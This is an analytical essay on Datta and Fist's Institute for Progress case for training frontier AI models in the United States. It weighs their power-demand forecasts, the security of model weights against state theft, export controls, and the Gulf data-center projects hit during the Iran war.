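# Arnab Datta's national-security case for building frontier AI compute in the United States

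## Who made the case and what it claims

*Compute in America* is a series of three reports on AI data centers, published between June 2024 and February 2025 by the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington. In the second and third reports, Arnab Datta and Tim Fist argue that the United States should host the computers that train the most capable AI models, partly for economic reasons and partly because American authorities could guard those models better at home than abroad. To bring this about, they propose that the federal government speed up permits and access to electricity for AI companies and, in return, require the companies to protect their data centers against theft by foreign states.

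### The authors and the reports

Datta trained as a lawyer and works on the financing and permitting of large infrastructure. He directed infrastructure policy at the institute when the series came out. According to his author page at American Affairs, a policy journal, he is now the institute's director of policy implementation and managing director of policy implementation at Employ America, an economic policy group. Earlier he worked for the Senate Judiciary Committee, Senator Michael Bennet and the law firm Crowell & Moring. Most of the recent work on his Employ America page is about oil reserves, critical minerals and permits rather than AI.

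Fist directs emerging technology policy at the institute and used to work as a machine-learning engineer. According to his profile at ITIF, a technology policy think tank, he is a doctoral candidate at Oxford working on the security of AI chips. His page at the institute lists several later reports on which chips the United States should sell to China. The institute's funding is relevant because the proposal would give AI companies something they badly want. According to its team page, the institute is funded by foundations such as the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Open Philanthropy, and accepts no donations from corporations or foreign governments.

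The institute's overview of the series, *Compute in America* (2024), dated June 10, set three goals: to build AI computing infrastructure in the United States, to develop new energy sources for it, and to improve the technology that protects AI companies' intellectual property. Part I, Brian Potter's *How to Build an AI Data Center* (2024), followed ten days later and is mostly about engineering. Potter describes buildings full of stacked computers that can draw 100 megawatts or more, all of which becomes heat that the cooling system must remove. He finds that electricity is fast becoming the tightest limit on construction. A data center takes a year or two to build, while new power can take three years or never arrive.

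Datta and Fist wrote the other two parts. Part II, *How to Build the Future of AI in the United States*, came out on October 23, 2024, and describes the problem. Part III, *Compute in America: A Policy Playbook*, came out on February 3, 2025, two weeks into Donald Trump's second term, and consists largely of proposed executive actions for the new administration.

### Clusters, training and inference

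Frontier AI compute means the specialized chips and data centers that train and run the most capable AI models. A cluster is a group of linked computers that work on one task, such as training a model. It may fill a single data center, but Fist explained in *Tim Fist and Arnab Datta on the Race to Build AI Infrastructure* (2025), a podcast interview for the legal publication Lawfare, that it may also span several. The industry measures these facilities by the power they draw. One gigawatt (GW) is about the output of a large nuclear reactor, and the clusters Datta and Fist have in mind would need 5 GW.

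Training produces a model, which is stored as a very large set of numbers called weights. Inference runs the finished model for users. Theft of the weights is a serious worry because anyone who copies them needs only enough chips to run the model, and doesn't have to pay the hundreds of millions of dollars that the original developer may have spent on training.

Both kinds of work need firm power, meaning electricity that is available around the clock, unlike solar or wind without storage. Part III puts the capital cost of a data center built around Nvidia's H100 chip at about $45,000 per chip, or $11,250 a year over a four-year life. Electricity for the same chip comes to about $552 a year, roughly 5% of that, so a company that lets its chips stand idle overnight wastes far more on hardware than it could save on power. Because electricity is such a small part of their costs, AI companies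 can easily afford it, but they have trouble getting it soon, which gives the government something to bargain with.

Much of the argument depends on a difference in where companies can put training and inference. They tend to run inference near users, who want quick answers, and so near the main fiber-optic routes. Inference is also easy to divide up, because serving a model takes tens of linked chips rather than tens of thousands. Older chips do the job reasonably well, since the speed at which a chip reads from its memory matters more than raw processing speed. Training has no users waiting on it, and Fist calls it "location agnostic", meaning that a company with land, power, chips and skilled staff can do it almost anywhere. In *What you need to know about AI data centers*, Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the industry, likewise treats power as the deciding factor in where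 AI data centers go. A company can choose nearly any region for a training cluster, but spreading one cluster over distant regions is hard because the chips exchange data at regular intervals and a delay in one place holds up all the others.

Because of this mobility, Datta and Fist argue, training is the part of the industry most likely to leave for a country with spare electricity. They say it is also the part that a government could most easily attract to places where power can be supplied quickly, such as the sites of retiring coal plants or federal land with good geothermal prospects.

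### The argument, premise by premise

Datta and Fist do not number their argument, which runs through both reports. Put in order, it has five premises:

1. Staying at the front of AI development will require clusters of about 5 GW by 2030.
2. Without a change in policy, companies will build much of this capacity abroad.
3. The country that hosts training can better protect the resulting models and oversee their development.
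4. American data centers still lack the defenses to stop a capable state from stealing those models.
5. The government should therefore trade faster power for stronger security.

The 5 GW figure is based on the growth of training computation and on company plans. According to Part II, the computation behind the largest training runs had grown about fivefold a year for fifteen years. Clusters had not needed to grow as fast, because developers still had room to train for longer and use their chips more efficiently. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 70 times the computation of GPT-3, but its cluster had only about six times the processing speed. Its training run lasted 95 days, compared with 15 for GPT-3, and its chips worked at 33% of their theoretical peak, compared with 20%.

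Datta and Fist then estimate how much more computation developers could get from clusters of the same size. Perfect use of the chips, which nobody expects, would increase it by a factor of about 2.5. Longer runs could add a further factor of 4.4 at most, because rather than run for over 14 months, a developer would do better to start later with newer chips and methods. Together these gains multiply to 11, enough to cover about 18 months of demand growing fivefold a year (5 to the power of 1.5 is roughly 11). After that, the clusters themselves have to grow.

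Microsoft and OpenAI were reportedly preparing a supercomputer of up to 5 GW for as early as 2028. Part II estimates that the largest clusters in 2030 will have upwards of a million chips and draw around 5 GW. The conversion from chips to gigawatts is the least precise part of this estimate. In the appendix to Part II, Datta and Fist assume that an H100 server draws about 1 kilowatt per chip, plus 30% for cooling and other overheads, so a million such chips would need about 1.3 GW. Reaching 5 GW would take several million chips, or chips that each draw much more power.

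Datta and Fist cite an estimate that better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. This could weaken the case for larger clusters, but they argue that developers use the gains to train more capable models instead of building smaller clusters, which was true up to 2024. The 5 GW figure is therefore what a company needs to lead, and one content to follow a year or two behind could manage with far less.

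Datta and Fist argue that much of this capacity will go abroad because AI's demand for power is forecast to outpace the growth of American generation. They say location matters for two reasons. The first is protection against theft, because American intelligence agencies have more resources and expertise than their counterparts elsewhere, and have the authority to respond to attacks on assets on American soil. The second is oversight, because a government has more say over how companies develop a model, and over who gets its dangerous capabilities, if the work happens within its borders.

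According to Part II, models will become priority targets for theft "if" they turn into sensitive national security assets. Fist explained that condition for Lawfare by pointing to companies that say they are a few years from systems able to carry out massive cyberattacks on their own or automate large parts of scientific research. "If this is true," he went on, the models need protection. The urgency of the security case therefore depends on what AI companies predict about their own products. The case may still be right, but readers who doubt those predictions have reason to doubt it to the same degree.

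Both reports state plainly that locating a model in the United States does not by itself secure it. Datta and Fist cite a 2024 report by RAND, a research organization with long experience of defense work, which found that protection against sophisticated attackers would take investment "well beyond what the default trajectory appears to be." They attribute the shortfall to a market failure. Strong security takes money and time, and a company that invests in it alone falls behind rivals that do not. Much of the harm from a theft would also fall on the public rather than on the company. Fist told Lawfare that AI companies would all choose being six months ahead over being the most secure company in America.

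Datta and Fist want the government to create Special Compute Zones, regions of the United States where companies could build clusters of at least 5 GW with fast permits and help with financing if they commit to defenses against state-backed hackers. A company that accepted would get its power sooner, which could make up for the time it spent on security. The institute repeated the idea in its 2025 submission to the government's AI Action Plan, where it named sabotage as a threat alongside theft.

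### Who argues what

Datta and Fist both signed the reports, so the whole argument is theirs jointly, but they covered different parts of it in interviews. On Lawfare, Datta took the questions about why energy projects stall, who bears their financial risk and how environmental law delays them, while Fist defined the technical terms and explained the market failure in security. The division is clearer in *Energy*, a ChinaTalk interview from early 2025, where Datta talked about geothermal wells, loans and turbine orders. When the conversation reached security requirements, the host, Jordan Schneider, put the question to Fist as the one who "wanted to add a requirement", and of the two, only Fist answered.

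In those answers, Fist sets a more modest security goal than the reports do. He expects even well-protected models to "get stolen" eventually. He thinks delaying theft is still worthwhile because he expects companies to use their strongest models internally before releasing them. During that period, the weights are easier to guard because few people and machines have access to them, and the company can use the model for further research and cyber defense. A company that serves its model from data centers around the world has to put the weights in those data centers too, which is a problem for the case for domestic training. Fist's argument partly addresses this problem by treating the months before that happens as the ones that matter most.

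Datta often brings up national security, but mostly as a source of legal power. The Defense Production Act is a US law that lets the president prioritize orders and finance production for national defense. Datta told ChinaTalk that a president could declare AI a national security priority and have manufacturers fill data centers' orders for gas turbines first. On Lawfare he discussed the national security exemptions in environmental law that might spare a project years of litigation. In these passages Datta treats security as a means of getting power plants built, whereas Fist treats it as the reason to attach conditions to them. The last answer on Lawfare, about Gulf investment and export controls, may be an exception. It appears under Datta's name, but Lawfare warns that software produced the transcript and that it may contain errors, so the answer is weak evidence of Datta's own view of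 the Gulf.

Datta stated his own motive most clearly in a short talk, *Compute in America: Playbook for Secure Clusters at Home*, on May 31, 2025. He gave it in Washington at Technical Innovations for AI Policy, a conference organized by the research group FAR.AI. He said that if AI is going to be central to scientific and economic progress, America should keep its competitive edge at home and "ensure that our adversaries can't misuse it." He then stated the bargain in a sentence or two and spent most of the remaining time on power, finance and permits. His main example was the Cardinal-Hickory Creek transmission line, which entered its first public regulatory process in 2014 and was not finished until 2024. In its recap of the conference, FAR.AI describes the talk as being about permitting.

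Datta also described the market failure differently that day. He said companies would love to build secure data centers in America, but doing so "requires a lot of capital." In the reports and in Fist's account, the problem is that companies are racing one another. Cheaper finance might be enough to fix a shortage of capital, but a race requires a rule that binds all the competitors. Datta's remark was only a few words in a short talk, so the written version, which carries both names, is the fairer one to test.

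### The security case and the economic case

Datta's sentence about motive contains two arguments, and the reports also make both. The economic argument is that the companies at the frontier of AI will capture a great deal of value, and that America should have the biggest clusters because they will determine which companies those are. Part II lists economic competitiveness, governance and security as separate benefits. The executive summary of Part III names only two "large advantages", economic value and protection from theft, and mentions oversight in a later sentence.

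The economic and security cases both support building clusters in the United States, but a cluster can satisfy one and not the other. A poorly guarded cluster in Texas would satisfy only the economic case, and a well-guarded one in a close ally's territory might satisfy only the security case. The economic case would hold even if no foreign state ever tried to steal a model. Only the security case gives the government a reason to demand anything from companies in return for faster power, but it also requires that the models are worth stealing, that building on American soil makes theft harder, and that companies will accept the government's conditions and meet them.

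## Will the computing power move abroad?

The bargain Datta and Fist propose makes sense only if AI companies need far more power than they have and would go abroad to get it. They predicted both. Two years later, data centers are growing about as fast as they expected, but American companies have built most of the largest ones in the United States.

### Is 5 GW still a good estimate?

The 5 GW estimate depends on whether training computation keeps growing about fivefold a year. In Part II of the Institute for Progress series, Datta and Fist consider whether a lack of training data could slow this growth. The data a model needs grows with the square root of the computation, so five more years of fivefold growth would multiply computation by about 3,000 and data by about 50. A leading model in 2030 would then need around 400 trillion words, slightly more than the 375 trillion words of public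 text that forecasters expect to exist by then. Datta and Fist think images, video and machine-generated data can make up the shortfall.

Part III puts 5 GW at about 50 times the size of the biggest clusters in early 2025. To grow that much by 2030, the largest cluster would have to double in power every 11 to 13 months. Recent growth has been about that fast. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the power needs of the leading machines had been doubling every 13 months. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

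The largest site that Epoch AI tracks is now Colossus 2 in Memphis, whose computers can draw 1,246 megawatts (MW). The largest planned site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) is Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, which should reach 2,263 MW in 2028. Cooling and other overheads would bring that to roughly 2.7 GW, and twice that would exceed 5 GW. Datta and Fist expected a 5 GW cluster to span several campuses anyway. A site's capacity is only an upper limit on the power behind a single training run, because the owner can divide the site among many jobs.

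The trend may not last. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI and Anthropic could increase their computing power faster than the world as a whole because they use a modest share of the total. Within a few years their share may be much larger, and then they could keep up the pace only if the whole industry built faster. Companies already spend nearly $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure.

### How much power AI will need

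To show that American power will run short, Datta and Fist compare the 30 GW of growth they expect in American generation by 2030 with five forecasts of how much more power AI will need worldwide. They calculated two of the forecasts from chip production. Two others use data from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks data center construction, and the last is from the bank Goldman Sachs. The versions marked "efficient" assume that cooling and other overheads fall from 30% of the computers' power to 5%.

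| Forecast | Growth in AI power demand | Period | Compared with 30 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip production | 130 GW | 2024–2030 | 433% |
| Chip production, efficient | 105 GW | 2024–2030 | 350% |
| SemiAnalysis | 90 GW | 2024–2028 | 300% |
| SemiAnalysis, efficient | 78 GW | 2024–2028 | 260% |
| Goldman Sachs | 20 GW | 2024–2030 | 67% |

The SemiAnalysis forecasts stop two years early, so the percentages understate them. If American generation grew by 5 GW a year, it would add only about 20 GW between 2024 and 2028.

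The 130 GW estimate starts with the 4.8 million AI chips that manufacturers shipped in 2023, about a fifth of them Google's own. Datta and Fist assume that shipments grow by 50% a year, in line with a forecast from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of these chips. They also assume that owners retire a quarter of their chips each year. A server with eight H100 chips can draw 10.2 kilowatts (kW), which at 80% use is 1.02 kW per chip. Google's chips need only about 0.28 kW. Averaging the two types and adding 30% for overheads gives about 1.13 kW per chip. The calculation then runs as follows:

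- Shipments in 2030: 4.8 million × 1.5⁷ ≈ 82 million chips.
- Chips in use: about 8 million at the end of 2024 and 123 million at the end of 2030.
- Growth in demand: 115 million chips × 1.13 kW ≈ 130 GW.

This works only if owners retire a quarter of each year's new chips along with a quarter of the old ones. If every new chip stays in use through its first year, the answer is about 173 GW.

Two figures in the main text of Part II don't fit the estimate of 130 GW of new demand. The text gives production in 2030 as around 40 million chips, which would mean growth of about 35% a year and only 67 GW of new demand. Reaching 130 GW takes 82 million chips, so the 40 million is probably the mistake. The text also puts AI's needs at 60% to 330% of the growth in American generation, but 130 GW is 433% of 30 GW. Neither mistake changes the conclusion, because even 67 GW is more than twice the 30 GW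 America was expected to add.

So far, demand has followed the high forecasts. Datta and Fist's method implies that AI would draw about 26 GW worldwide by the end of 2026. The 99 data centers on Epoch AI's list have a capacity of 20.4 GW including overheads, and Epoch AI estimates that they hold 46% of the world's AI computing power. If the rest uses power at a similar rate, world capacity is about 44 GW. Data centers typically draw 60% to 80% of their capacity, so they would draw 27 to 35 GW in total. This estimate is rough because the list's true coverage could be anywhere from 30% to 79%. Still, it suggests that AI's power use, which was around 10 GW in 2024, has already grown by about as much as Goldman Sachs expected by 2030. Goldman Sachs' *Bridging the Gap* puts growth by 2030 at 100 GW.

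### Does a shortage mean that training leaves?

If the world needs 130 GW more power for AI and the United States adds 30 GW, most new AI data centers will have to be built abroad. But some of them would have been built there anyway, because the 130 GW includes what Chinese and European companies build at home. The security argument also concerns only the clusters that train the most capable models, and 30 GW could power six 5 GW clusters.

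Datta and Fist anticipate part of this objection. They accept that the government could reserve new power for training and let inference go abroad, but they think most training might have to leave even then, because developers can trade one kind of computation for the other. By using up to ten times as much computation for training, a developer can produce a model that needs as little as a tenth of the computation to run. A company that used 99% of its computation for inference could therefore cut its total by up to 80%, which pushes companies toward a roughly even split. Google reported that inference took about 60% of its AI computation between 2019 and 2021. An even split of 130 GW would leave 65 GW for training, still more than twice the American increase. However, that 65 GW covers every kind of training by every company in the world, and frontier models need only part of it.

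The 30 GW figure is weak. It comes from a forecast the US Energy Information Administration made in 2021, before the AI boom. Datta and Fist treat it as fixed, although customers who will pay almost anything for power give developers a strong reason to build more. Supply can respond quickly to prices, as it has in Texas. The state grid's peak solar output rose from 4 GW in December 2020 to 29.8 GW in September 2025, according to Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*. Solar power isn't firm, so this growth doesn't directly solve the shortage, but Datta and Fist accept that batteries can fill the gap.

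Newer forecasts are much higher. S&P Global expects electricity use on the American grid to rise by 17% between 2025 and 2030. Since Americans use about 4,000 terawatt-hours a year, that means nearly 80 GW more demand on average. S&P Global doubts that the grid alone can supply it and expects data centers to rely partly on their own generators. The National Center for Energy Analytics concludes in *The Rise of AI* that the country has the technical ability to build the gas wells, pipelines and power plants that AI needs, and that the main obstacles are institutions and regulation. This is close to Datta's view.

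The strongest argument that America already has enough power is that utilities build for the few hours a year when demand peaks, so much of their capacity stands idle the rest of the time. Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated that the existing grid could serve another 76 GW of demand if the new customers cut their use for 0.25% of the year, or about 22 hours. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) also questions the consensus that AI requires an expensive expansion of the power system. Losing 22 hours is tiny compared with waiting a year or more for a new power plant, which answers the usual objection that AI chips cost too much to leave idle. Delivery is a harder problem, because spare capacity spread across the country does not provide a gigawatt at one site. In *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, the Center for Strategic and International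 Studies (CSIS) takes the opposite view and treats electricity as the tightest limit on American computing power.

Datta and Fist also say that since 2020, America has developed around 70% of the world's most compute-intensive models. They use the figure to show how much the country has to lose if data centers move. According to a footnote, it covers models that were the largest at the time of their release, and assigns each to the country where its developer is based. If OpenAI trained its next model in Abu Dhabi, the model would still count as American. The figure therefore shows that American companies lead, but not where they train their models. Using more recent Epoch AI data, Poleg finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the computation behind leading models, but that count also assigns models by the developer's country.

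### What other countries offer

The Gulf states have cheap fossil fuels and sovereign wealth funds worth trillions of dollars, which can pay for construction so that computing companies don't have to. Datta and Fist cite a forecast that the United Arab Emirates would triple the power its data centers use between 2022 and 2026. They give three main examples of companies looking abroad, all from 2024. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, to build data centers in the region. The investment firm BlackRock planned a $30 billion infrastructure fund with an Emirati sovereign wealth fund. Scala, an American-owned data center company, proposed a $50 billion campus in Brazil that would draw up to 4.7 GW, to serve customers who could not find power in the United States.

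These examples show interest, but none is a decision to train a frontier model abroad. Scala was still looking for customers. The BlackRock fund was to invest worldwide, so Gulf money could just as easily pay for data centers in Texas. Since then, American companies have agreed to take part in a planned 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, which is much stronger evidence that the Gulf can attract them.

Cheap energy is the weakest part of the Gulf's offer, because electricity costs little compared with chips. The Gulf's money may matter more as construction grows. Epoch AI reported in June 2026 that spending on equipment and buildings by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course in the third quarter to exceed the cash from their operations.

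Speed matters most, according to *The Compute Coalition*, a report by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank. They modeled the lifetime value of a 100 MW AI data center in ten countries. A one-year delay costs an American site $543 million, more than 5% of its value, while a doubling of electricity prices costs $441 million. Getting from project approval to first operation takes about 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany. Before they account for the war in the Gulf, the UAE ranks first and the United States second, with the UAE's value 3.5% higher.

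Datta and Fist's argument lacks this comparison. They compare American power supply with world demand, but a company deciding where to build compares the United States with other countries, most of which are slower. The American lead is small, though, and one more year of delay would drop the United States to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. The model also assumes a favorable state such as Texas and counts time only after a project has its main permits, so it leaves out part of the delay that Datta most wants to shorten.

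### China's power and its chips

According to Part II, China has added an average of 50 GW of generation a year since 2010, compared with about 5 GW in the United States. An analyst cited by Delaware Valley Journal says China connected 429 GW to its grid in 2024, ten times the American total. That figure is the new plants' peak output, and 83% of it was wind and solar, which produce far less than their peak on average. China also has the money to build data centers. Part III reports that the state-owned Bank of China committed $140 billion to AI data centers for companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba.

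But China cannot get enough advanced chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data center in Inner Mongolia that needs 170 MW to provide the computing power of 81,000 H100s. Colossus 2 provides the equivalent of 1,475,000 H100s with 1,246 MW, or about two and a half times as much computing power per megawatt. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, partly because US export controls restrict the equipment and memory it can buy. China's example shows how fast a country can add electrical power, but it has little bearing on whether American companies will move their training abroad.

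### Where the chips went

In May 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance and China 15%. Its latest estimate, in *Geopolitics of AI*, uses customs and production records and finds that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The two estimates use different methods, so the small difference between them does not show a decline. The newer one also adds up several years of shipments, so a recent move abroad would be slow to show up in it.

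Five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. But those companies can place their chips in any country that American export rules allow, so we can't tell from their growing share where the chips are.

The five largest AI data centers on Epoch AI's list are all in the United States:

| Data center | Location | Power for computing |
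|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | Tennessee | 1,246 MW |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | Indiana | 1,037 MW |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | Texas | 824 MW |
| Meta Prometheus | Ohio | 676 MW |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | Georgia | 636 MW |

The five sites with the largest planned capacity are American too. Epoch AI covers the United States more thoroughly than other countries and includes planned sites only once construction has started, so it may miss some foreign projects. But it is unlikely to have missed a working gigawatt site, because it looks for large sites first.

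The 99 sites on the list, most of them American and most opened since 2024, draw roughly 12 to 16 GW. Datta and Fist used a forecast of about 15 GW of growth for the whole country over those three years. Companies evidently found power that the forecast did not include, some of it from gas turbines on their own sites.

Datta and Fist predicted a move abroad only if policy stayed the same, and it changed somewhat. In January 2025, President Biden opened federal land to AI data centers. A week later, President Trump declared an energy emergency and promised faster approval of power plants. These changes may have helped American companies reach gigawatt scale at home, but the companies did so without the Special Compute Zones that Datta and Fist proposed.

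### What slows construction in the United States

Power is still the main obstacle. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that in 2024, new power projects above 20 MW waited a median of 30 months for approval to connect to the grid and another 35 months to begin operating. Large power transformers take more than two years to arrive, and sometimes five. Gas turbines are also scarce. GE Vernova, the largest manufacturer, had sold its production beyond 2030, according to Part III. A company that can get turbines can have power much sooner than by waiting for a grid connection, and OpenAI powered up the first part of its Abilene site in 13 months.

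A shortage of skilled workers adds to the delays, partly by slowing the production of electrical transformers. The shortage seems to be a smaller problem than power, and it affects other countries too. Phillips-Robins and colleagues find that differences in labor costs have little effect on where a data center is most profitable, because chips and other computing equipment account for most of the cost.

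Local opposition is a growing problem. Minnesota restricted data centers' use of electricity and water, and a state legislator said that Amazon then dropped several projects it had been considering there. This account comes from *Boom or bust?*, published by American Experiment, a conservative think tank that opposed the law. Elsewhere, lawsuits have challenged data center moratoria as unconstitutional. A company that one state turns away can usually try another before it looks abroad, and Texas alone has 15 of the sites on Epoch AI's list. Opposition would become a national problem if enough states followed Minnesota, because the remaining sites would have longer waits for power.

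The government therefore has something valuable to offer companies, faster access to power, even if few of them are about to leave. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a year's delay costs more than $500 million for every 100 MW. At that rate, a company building a 5 GW cluster would gain about $27 billion by getting its power a year sooner, and could afford to spend much of that on security.

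## Is a model safer on American soil than in the Gulf?

Datta and Fist argue for training frontier models at home because American intelligence agencies can better defend a site there, the government can oversee the work, and companies that build abroad may run into new export controls. The argument about defense is sound for some kinds of theft. Oversight depends more on who owns the company and the chips than on where they are, and events since 2025 have mostly weakened the argument about export controls. The war with Iran then added a more dramatic reason to avoid the Gulf, which Datta and Fist had not stressed.

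### Defending a site against theft

In Part III of the Institute for Progress series, Datta and Fist write that thieves are less likely to target a data center in the United States and less likely to succeed if they do. They base this on a judgment about the strength and legal authority of American agencies. Part III gives no figures comparing thefts at home and abroad.

How much American agencies can help depends on how the thief gets in. A hacker who breaks into a company's network can copy the weights without going near the building, so it makes little difference whether the servers are in Texas or Abu Dhabi. If an engineer in San Francisco can reach the weights, so can someone who steals that engineer's login. The agencies can warn a company about such attacks, but they can do so at its foreign sites too.

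Location matters more for the people and equipment on the site. Part III asks agencies such as the FBI and the National Security Agency to screen staff who handle sensitive hardware, watch for insiders, guard shipments of equipment and test data centers with the most sophisticated attacks they know. They can do this most easily in their own country. Abroad they would need permission from the host government, which might itself want a copy of the model. Even a friendly owner with physical control of the servers has a better chance of copying what runs on them than a distant hacker does. This is a practical worry in Abu Dhabi, where Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser, controls G42, the company leading the country's largest AI project, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

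A model is therefore safer on American soil, but not completely safe. An employee in Texas can also take a bribe, and Datta and Fist want the government to start the screening and testing. Better hardware could also narrow the gap between countries. Confidential computing, which protects data while a chip is processing it, could in principle stop a building's owner from reading the weights inside. But Part III lists a version that works across whole clusters as a subject for government research, so companies could not rely on it when the report came out.

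The protection also ends once a developer runs its model abroad. OpenAI's models already run on chips inside the UAE, where they help Abu Dhabi officials check food imports against government rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*).

### Does control follow the company or the site?

Datta and Fist's second claim is that building in the United States lets the government "meaningfully oversee" the development of powerful models and keep them from people who would misuse them. The obvious objection is that American law already applies to American companies and American chips abroad.

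On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic, an American company, to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. Lawfare describes the episode in its October 2026 article "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System". The department had the power to do this without a Special Compute Zone or any agreement about how Anthropic ran its data centers.

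The same order would probably have worked if Anthropic had trained the models in Abu Dhabi, because its managers, staff and most of its assets would still have been within reach of American courts. The episode can't prove this, since much of Anthropic's computing power is also in the United States. But it does show that the government can control a model's release without first deciding where companies build data centers.

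A data center's location matters more when the model's developer doesn't own the chips. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, G42 probably owns the chips at the first large data center on the Abu Dhabi campus, and OpenAI is to use them. The American government could order OpenAI to delete its weights from those chips. But G42 might have kept a copy, and American officials could not search the building for it without Emirati consent. They could threaten to block chip sales to G42, which is a serious threat because AI chips last only about four years, but blocking sales would not recover the weights.

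Location also matters more for foreign companies. If a French or Emirati developer trained a model in Texas, the data center's location might be the main thing that brought the work under American control. Datta and Fist are mostly concerned with American companies, which the government can oversee in other ways wherever they train.

### The changing export controls

Datta and Fist's third claim in Part III is that building abroad carries a commercial risk, because companies that do so may face "continuously expanding" American controls on advanced chips. As of February 2025, the history of those controls supported the claim. The first controls on AI chips, in 2022, focused on China. A 2023 update extended them to 43 more countries, many in the Middle East and some, such as Saudi Arabia and Jordan, longtime American partners.

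In its final week, the Biden administration went further with the AI Diffusion Rule, which capped the number of chips that many foreign data centers could receive. The rule divided the world into close allies, countries under arms embargoes such as China, and a large middle group that included the UAE and Saudi Arabia. An American company could get general permission to build in the middle group if it kept at least half of its AI computing power in the United States and no more than 7% in any one middle-group country. To place 1 GW in the UAE, a company would have needed more than 14 GW in total. The rule came close to making Datta and Fist's preference a legal requirement.

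The Commerce Department announced on May 13, 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before the main requirements were due to start, so companies never had to comply. In November it allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. By September 2026, the Trump administration had agreed to give the UAE the same access to top chips that European countries have, as the Wall Street Journal reported in *The Gulf's AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026).

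Export controls on the Gulf expanded until early 2025 and have loosened since. A company that avoided the region because of Part III's warning would have been right that the rules were unstable but wrong about which way they would change. That instability is a problem for anyone planning a data center that takes years to build. But it comes from American policy, which the government can change at any time, and doesn't affect whether a model in Abu Dhabi is easier to steal. The Anthropic order also showed that a company can run into export controls without building abroad.

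Fist was more concerned about China. According to TBPN Digest's *Tim Fist on the Nvidia China H20 chip saga* (2025), he argued in a May 2025 interview that the government should limit both the chips China can buy abroad and those it can make. He reasoned that slightly worse chips could still be enough if China had far more of them. By that standard, the main question about a Gulf data center is whether Chinese users can use its chips, by smuggling them out or renting time on them. Datta's opinion of the Gulf deals is harder to establish.

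### The Abu Dhabi campus

The largest test of these concerns is a campus that the UAE announced in May 2025, during a visit by President Trump. The plan was for 5 GW of data centers on ten square miles of Abu Dhabi. G42 leads the project, with American technology companies as partners.

In return for advanced American chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in data centers in the United States. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said American companies would operate the data centers in Abu Dhabi. These terms mainly address the danger that China will get or rent the chips. They help less against theft of model weights, though an American operator can decide who enters the server rooms and who can log in.

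The first phase is a 1 GW cluster called Stargate UAE. OpenAI said in *Introducing Stargate UAE* that it had developed the plan "in close coordination with the U.S. government" and expected 200 MW to start running in 2026. The export terms reportedly allow G42 or its partner Oracle to acquire 100,000 leading Nvidia chips a year. Epoch AI expects the first 200 MW to provide as much computing power as 253,000 H100s. A GB300 chip has roughly the computing power of 2.5 H100s, so one year's allowance would almost fill those 200 MW. An annual allowance also gives American officials a regular chance to withhold chips if the UAE breaks its promises.

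It isn't clear that anyone planned to train frontier models in the Gulf. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, said the finished cluster would connect every Emirati government agency and company to the most advanced models, which means using it for inference rather than training.

### The Iranian strikes

The war with Iran began in February 2026. American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and Iran retaliated mainly against the Gulf states, as CSIS's *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf* recounts. The Journal reports that Iran launched drones at American data centers the day after the first strikes. The attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and a third in Bahrain.

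More than six months later, one Amazon site in Abu Dhabi and another in Bahrain were still mostly offline. Amazon told customers to move their data to other regions and gave no date for finishing repairs. Some customers permanently lost data, according to *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* (Tangermann, 2026).

In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that threatened Stargate UAE and showed a map of its supposed location. Two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has been attacked by Iran during the war. American forces can help defend a data center there, but their presence also attracts attacks. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) similarly blames the United States for making the data centers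 themselves targets by putting them to military use.

Emirati officials have since been reconsidering the design of the campus, six people told Reuters. Four of them said the single site would probably become a network of data centers across the country. Officials are considering air defenses, blast-resistant concrete and underground buildings, and might put the most sensitive facilities inside mountains. The first phase is expected to go ahead with some added protection. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

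Spreading the project across several sites would make it harder for Iran to destroy all of it. It could also make the project less useful for training, though the distances in a country as small as the UAE may be manageable. More sites would also mean more buildings and staff to monitor for theft.

OpenAI was supposed to be the first tenant and eventually take 20% of the campus, or 1 GW. In mid-September, people familiar with the matter told the Journal that OpenAI still had not signed a lease and that the deal appeared to have stalled. OpenAI didn't respond to the Journal, but a few days earlier it had told Reuters it was making "good progress on the infrastructure". Epoch AI's November update still lists no working capacity at the site. Epoch projects 200 MW by December 2026. Its latest satellite image is from November 2025, before the war, so the projection is weak evidence that construction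 has stayed on schedule.

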